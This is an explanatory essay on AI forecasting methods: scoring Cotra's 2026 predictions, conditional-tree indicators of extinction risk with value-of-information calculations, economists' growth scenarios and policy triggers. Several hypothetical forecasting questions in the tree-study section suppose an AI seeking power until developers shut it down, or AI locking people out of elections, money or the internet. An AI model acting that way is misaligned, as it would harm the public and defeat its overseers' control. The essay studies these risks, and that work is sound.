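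The forecasts of METR's time horizon may be impossible to score properly. In January, Cotra expected a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The old trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she went higher because progress had recently been faster. A month later, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra guessed in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, but doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure it.

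The survey asked for the doubling time of the time horizon instead, and its rule is very exact. The organisers take every model that set a record in the 12 months up to the latest record, fit a straight line to the logarithms of their time horizons, and calculate

doubling time = ln 2 / slope

A bettor on Manifold's question *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* pointed out that it would still resolve to 3.7 months if METR published no more measurements after Opus 4.6. The answer for 2026 would then be based almost entirely on models from 2025.

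Cotra also described ten tasks in plain words. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of the five easier ones by the end of the year, and about 20% for each of the five harder ones. If those probabilities were right, AI would do about five of the ten. In *Hurtling through 2026*, she scored them in August:

| Area | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Finish Pokémon about as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
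| Events | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film good enough for a festival: not done, but possible by December |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour game: probably done | Make a ten-hour game as good as a well-regarded one: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

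Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% sooner than she had expected. But three or four tasks were done with more than four months left, which fits her original probabilities well. The paper-writing task was hard to score because AI had proved new theorems but, according to some of her readers, couldn't yet explain them well enough to write the paper alone.

She had also given a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and still progress at least 75% as fast. This does not seem to have happened at Anthropic, where, Infobae reports, staff said at the end of METR's review in late October that research was advancing mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous work. If the year ends without such automation, Cotra's Brier score on this question will be 0.01.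 As with Tetlock's question about nuclear war, people who gave lower probabilities will score better, whether or not their estimates were more sensible.

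## Conditional questions: linking near-term events to distant AI outcomes

The organisers of the 2022 tournament hoped that accuracy on early questions would show whose forecasts for 2100 to trust, but they found almost no relationship between early accuracy and forecasts for 2100. Another approach is to ask forecasters in advance which nearer events would change their long-term forecasts, and by how much. They answer with conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. Someone might put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% overall, but at 26% if a certain publicly observable warning sign appears by 2030.

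### From interviews to questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts, mostly on AI and its risks, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction. The interviewer then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee chose one, gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened, and repeated the exercise for later dates. The answers form a "conditional tree", a diagram that branches wherever an event may or may not happen and ends each path with a probability of extinction.

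Most of the suggestions were too vague to check. One interviewee described a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of some important part of life, causing significant harm, and the response is inadequate. The research team turned this into a question that resolves "yes" if any of several things happens in a country by 2030, such as AI systems stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or restricting internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months. The new question doesn't require an inadequate response. The team sometimes removed conditions to make an event more likely, because people learn little from a question whose answer already seems almost certain.

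The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, who all put the risk of extinction at 1% or less, spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used their answers to help choose which questions to study further. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of 13 questions from the trees, and considered ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts worried about AI answered three or six questions each.

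### Value of information

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to rank the questions by how much each answer would change a forecaster's mind, taking into account how likely each answer was. They called this the value of information. If U is the distant outcome and C is the nearer event, then

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a yes-or-no outcome, the divergence of a new probability q from an old probability p is

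D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

It is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025), an essay by one of the study's co-authors, gives computer code for the same calculation.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the outcome is 10% likely and the indicator is 20% likely. If the indicator occurs, the outcome becomes 26% likely, and if not, 6% likely. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 0.26 + 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.10. Then

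D(0.26, 0.10) ≈ 0.1036

D(0.06, 0.10) ≈ 0.0102

value of information ≈ 0.2 × 0.1036 + 0.8 × 0.0102 ≈ 0.029

This is the improvement in logarithmic score that the forecaster expects from learning whether the indicator occurred. The expected score on the outcome is −0.325 without that knowledge and −0.296 with it, an improvement of 0.029. An indicator that always revealed the outcome would raise the score to zero, so no question could be worth more than 0.325 to this forecaster. The indicator is worth 0.029 / 0.325, or about 8.9% of that maximum.

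Rare events score poorly even when they would change a forecast greatly. An event with a 1% chance of happening that would raise the same forecaster's probability from 10% to 90% scores about 5.5% of the maximum, less than the more ordinary indicator. Using a percentage of the maximum also makes different forecasters' scores comparable, because someone who already puts the outcome at 0.1% has little uncertainty left to remove.

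### The most informative questions

On this measure, the tree questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the platform questions for the same period (p = .025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. The table shows some of the scores as percentages of the maximum.

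| Event | Resolves by | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does little to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of their money, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
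| Developers shut down an expensive AI because it sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think cheap, extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AI is both generally capable and aligned (reliably shares its developers' goals) | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Platform question: OpenAI announces that it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence | 2027 | 0.28% | Not asked |
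| Platform question: machines match human intelligence | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Even the superforecasters' best question would remove only 6.34% of their uncertainty. Their best question for 2030 would remove 3.55%, and most of that comes from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The question would remove 25% of that person's uncertainty, compared with an average of about 0.5% for the other seven. Without that one answer, the tree questions for 2030 would have been about six times as informative as the platform questions, instead of nine times.

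The comparison also favours the trees because the researchers chose most of the tree questions for being rated informative, but chose the platform questions for their popularity. The superforecasters also doubted that AI would cause extinction. The worried experts rated only two platform questions, but one of these, about machines matching human intelligence by 2040, scored higher with them than every tree question for 2030. The study is good evidence that a deliberate search finds questions that sceptics consider more informative, but much weaker evidence that the trees find better questions for everyone.

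The two groups sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same event. If no capable, aligned AI exists by 2070, the experts' probability of extinction would rise by half on average, while the superforecasters' would fall by a fifth. The researchers suggest that the superforecasters assumed this meant nobody had built a very capable AI of any kind. The experts may have been thinking of a world with capable but unaligned AI.

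Seven superforecasters also considered all 16 combinations of four warning signs: AI shutting people out, feasible pathogens, a million deaths, and an AI seeking power. If all four happened, their average probability of extinction would rise from 0.94% to about 10%, still below the 17% that the worried experts already give. If none happened, it would fall to about 0.3%.

### Expected changes of mind and accuracy

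Value of information measures how far people expect to change their minds, not whether they would be right to do so. In the worked example, suppose the indicator is unrelated to the outcome, which is 10% likely either way. The forecaster would still move to 26% or 6%, and their expected logarithmic score would worsen by about 0.026, almost as much as they had expected it to improve.

McCaslin and colleagues concede that nobody knows how accurate people are at conditional forecasts, or at forecasts of events decades away. Their participants often made the conjunction error at first, giving probabilities that made extinction and the indicator together more likely than extinction alone. The survey software asked them to revise such answers. The researchers propose asking participants again after 2030 to see whether their probabilities moved as they had predicted. That would test how well people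 know their own reasoning, but not how accurate their extinction forecasts are.

There is some evidence that people change their minds for reasons the trees leave out. Between July 2023 and early 2024, one superforecaster's probability of extinction rose from 0.1% to 0.4%, and another's rose from 1% to 4.2%, although none of the questions had resolved. Other news, or the exercise itself, may have changed their minds.

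Molly sees the second possibility as a benefit. In the essay's example, an expert puts an outcome at 10% without much thought, then considers a related event and arrives at 13%. An invented set of numbers shows how. If the event has a 25% chance, and the outcome is 40% likely if it happens and 4% likely if it doesn't, then

0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.13

The reasons for the new number are clearer, and others can dispute any of its three parts. It isn't necessarily more accurate, because people often raise a probability just because someone has described the outcome in more detail.

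A conditional forecast is also easy to mistake for a claim about cause and effect. Commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, a reader was surprised that the worried experts thought extinction more than twice as likely with a warning shot as without one, since a warning shot might frighten governments into acting and so make extinction less likely. A warning shot could have that effect and still be evidence of greater danger, just as hearing a fire alarm should raise a person's estimate of the chance of fire damage even though alarms reduce the damage. The interviewee who suggested the warning shot had also specified an inadequate response, and keeping that condition would have answered most of the objection. The superforecasters' top question, about a million deaths, did keep such a condition.

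The method also takes a lot of work. Collecting and rating the questions required interviews, question writers, and hours of forecasters' time, and the experts were much less willing to rate questions than to suggest them. At a small event in 2023, Molly and a colleague had people rate questions without knowing whether a person or an AI model had written them. The raters found the AI-written questions more informative on average, so AI might now make much of the work faster.

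### The economy under three kinds of AI progress

Researchers can also choose a few possible futures and ask everyone to forecast the same outcomes in each, instead of searching for informative events. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, did this with five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and only about 3% of invited experts finished it. The researchers adjusted the economists' results because younger and European economists were more likely to take part.

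Participants made four sets of forecasts for the American economy in 2030 and 2050, one with everything taken into account and one for each of three scenarios of what AI can do by 2030:

- With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- With moderate progress, it can do almost all five-day programming jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
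- With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and can do years of research in months or days.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, so participants had to judge separately how quickly companies would adopt it. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The superforecasters gave rapid progress 13% and the public 18%. The table shows the economists' median forecasts for 2050.

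| Measure | Recent figure | Forecast overall | Forecast with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in GDP (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Workers' share of national income | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

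Even with rapid AI progress, the economists forecast growth close to that of the decades after the Second World War. Many of them expected AI to spread slowly, as electricity and personal computers did, and thought shortages of energy and chips would hold it back. The people from AI companies and policy research expected annual growth of 5.3% by 2050 in that scenario.

Comparing scenarios gives a rough estimate of AI's effect. The economists expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall by 7 percentage points by 2050 with rapid progress and by 2.8 with slow progress. The difference of 4.2 points is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million. They warn that worlds with rapid and slow AI progress would probably differ in other ways too, so AI may not account for the whole gap.

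### Disagreement within a scenario

Fixing the scenario for AI progress did little to bring economists' growth forecasts together, so their disagreement is not mainly about how fast AI will improve. For growth up to 2030, the standard deviation of their combined forecast was 1.49 percentage points overall. It fell to 1.36 when the researchers ruled out rapid progress and rose to 1.98 when they assumed it.

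Karger and colleagues divided the variance of the combined forecasts into four parts. They treated each forecast as a draw of a scenario, then an economist, then an outcome from that economist's range.

| Source of variation | GDP growth, 2030 | Labor force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
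| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variation is uncertainty that the economists share. Almost all of their disagreement is about what AI would do to the economy. The researchers contrast this with Cunningham's argument that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve.

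The raw forecasts suggest the same thing. The middle half of the economists gave rapid progress a 7% to 20% chance. They expected growth to be about one percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it, so raising that chance from 7% to 20% raises a growth forecast by only about 0.13 points. Their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario varied much more, with the middle half running from 2.9% to 4.5%.

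The 0.3% figure is probably too low, though. The researchers had full ranges only for the overall forecasts and the rapid scenario, so they combined slow and moderate progress into one scenario. The economists disagreed most about how likely slow progress was, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 17% to 60%. Moving 43 percentage points of probability from moderate to slow progress lowers expected growth by about 0.26 points (0.43 × 0.6), and the calculation counts this as disagreement about economics. This effect is small compared with the spread in the economists' overall growth forecasts, whose middle half ran from 2% to 3%, so it weakens the conclusion without reversing it.

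Participants may also have interpreted "rapid progress" differently, with some picturing AI that barely surpassed humans and others picturing AI far beyond them. Karger and colleagues judged from the written explanations that this mattered little. They also thought that showing participants historical data might have kept the forecasts too close to past growth.

The first two rows of the table imply that finding out whether rapid AI progress had happened would remove only about 5% of the variance in the economists' combined growth forecasts for 2030. That is similar to the best tree question's 6.34%, although the two studies measure uncertainty differently. To learn much more about the economy, forecasters would need indicators of how AI's abilities turn into growth, such as how fast companies adopt AI and whether their output rises.

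### Scenarios without probabilities

Other researchers describe several futures without giving them probabilities. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for policymakers by researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five such scenarios year by year. Most of them branch into different endings.

| Scenario | Main development | Yearly growth of the largest training run, at first |
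|---|---|---|
| The Plateau | Progress slows as high-quality data runs out. | 2.5 times |
| Big AI | A few American companies dominate, and capable agents still need human oversight. | 3 times |
| Diplomacy | A serious AI incident slows development. | 3.25 times |
| Arms Race | The US and China compete for a decisive advantage. | 3.25 times |
| Take-off | AI speeds up its own improvement. | 3.5 times |

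To build the set, the Centre for Future Generations team listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI. It then dropped those that were mainly causes or effects of others, such as a public backlash or job losses, and kept nine. It turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, or whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, China and the EU, have signed a binding agreement to limit AI.

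Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹, or 512, combinations of answers. The team discarded the ones it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. For example, it ruled out a US–China arms race in which AI can't speed up AI research, because governments would have less reason to race. That rule alone removes a quarter of the combinations. The team grouped the rest into about ten storylines and revised them with advice from 20 experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland.

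The team considered giving the scenarios probabilities but decided that policymakers would learn more from thinking through each future and the decisions that lead to it. It still had to judge likelihood, because discarding a combination as implausible amounts to giving it a probability close to zero. The team also left out futures in which powerful open models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It thought these futures plausible but less relevant to policy. A reader who treats the five scenarios as a fair sample of what might happen will therefore expect too much misuse.

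Parts of the scenarios can still be checked. In the Take-off scenario, the best score on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, reaches 1.21 by the end of 2025. In the slower scenarios it rises in small steps from 0.75. The actual figure was 1.13, though the scores may not be fully comparable. In the Plateau scenario, AI progress has nearly stalled by late 2026, but METR found in November that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed. The Plateau therefore failed as a description of 2026. Because it came with no probability, nobody can tell whether its authors thought it 5% or 50% likely, or whether they should be surprised.

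### Planning for every future or weighing them

Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, argues for scenario planning in an EA Forum post. Experts disagree widely about AI, their answers change with the wording of the question, and there are no comparable past events for calculating how often such transitions go well. Forecasters on Metaculus did only slightly better than chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress. A government that prepares for a single predicted future is therefore taking a large risk, and would do better to test its plans against several possible futures.

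Combining factors soon produces too many scenarios. The economist Korinek used three scenarios that differ only in when AGI arrives. Combining these with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe gives nine. One study described by Convergence Analysis had 14 factors, with more than 15 million possible combinations. Its researchers used an expert survey and a computer to reduce these to four scenarios, so the result still depended on expert forecasts.

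Considering one factor at a time is simpler but can give the wrong answer. Someone might prefer AGI to arrive later to leave more time for safety research. But if making AI safe turns out to be easy, an early arrival might be better because people would benefit sooner.

Convergence Analysis accepts that few plans will work in every scenario, so planners have to judge which scenarios are more likely. Often a rough judgment is enough. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on a programme that would prevent $10 billion of damage if AI progress is fast, and would do nothing otherwise. The programme is worth its cost if the chance of fast progress is above 10%. Officials whose estimates range from 15% to 60% can all support it, and a more precise estimate would not change their decision. If their estimates range from 2% to 20%, they need a better forecast before they can agree.

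A set of scenarios without probabilities can show that a plan would fail in an arms race, but a minister who must choose whether to prepare for an arms race or a plateau needs at least an opinion about which is more likely.

### Triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which observable events should make a government reconsider its plans. Their examples are AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising plans that assume AGI is far away. When to respond should also depend on the policy. Officials can adjust programmes for workers as they see jobs disappear, but they should adjust safety measures earlier, when AI gains a dangerous ability.

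They also want forecasters to ask how outcomes would change under different policies. Karger and colleagues did this for six proposals. The economists expected a universal basic income of $1,000 a month to lower the share of adults in the labor force by 2 percentage points by 2030, with or without rapid AI progress. They expected a government job guarantee to raise that share more than any other proposal would, but only 14% of them supported one, so a forecast of a policy's effects can inform a decision but doesn't settle it.

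Triggers are conditional questions with a plan attached, and the tree study shows how far a government can rely on them. In the worked example, the outcome is 26% likely if the indicator occurs, so 74% of alarms would be false. The indicator also comes before the outcome in only about half of the cases where the outcome happens:

0.2 × 0.26 / 0.10 = 0.52

A government that waited for this indicator before preparing would therefore be caught unprepared 48% of the time. It would need to watch several indicators and make some preparations without waiting for any of them.

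Triggers need resolution criteria as much as forecasts do. "Substantially automated" could mean that AI writes the code, or that it also chooses the experiments. Outsiders would have to rely on AI companies for the figures, so Sarma and colleagues want the companies to agree on a standard way to measure automation. METR's tasks are also too short to test reliably whether AI can complete projects that take several weeks.
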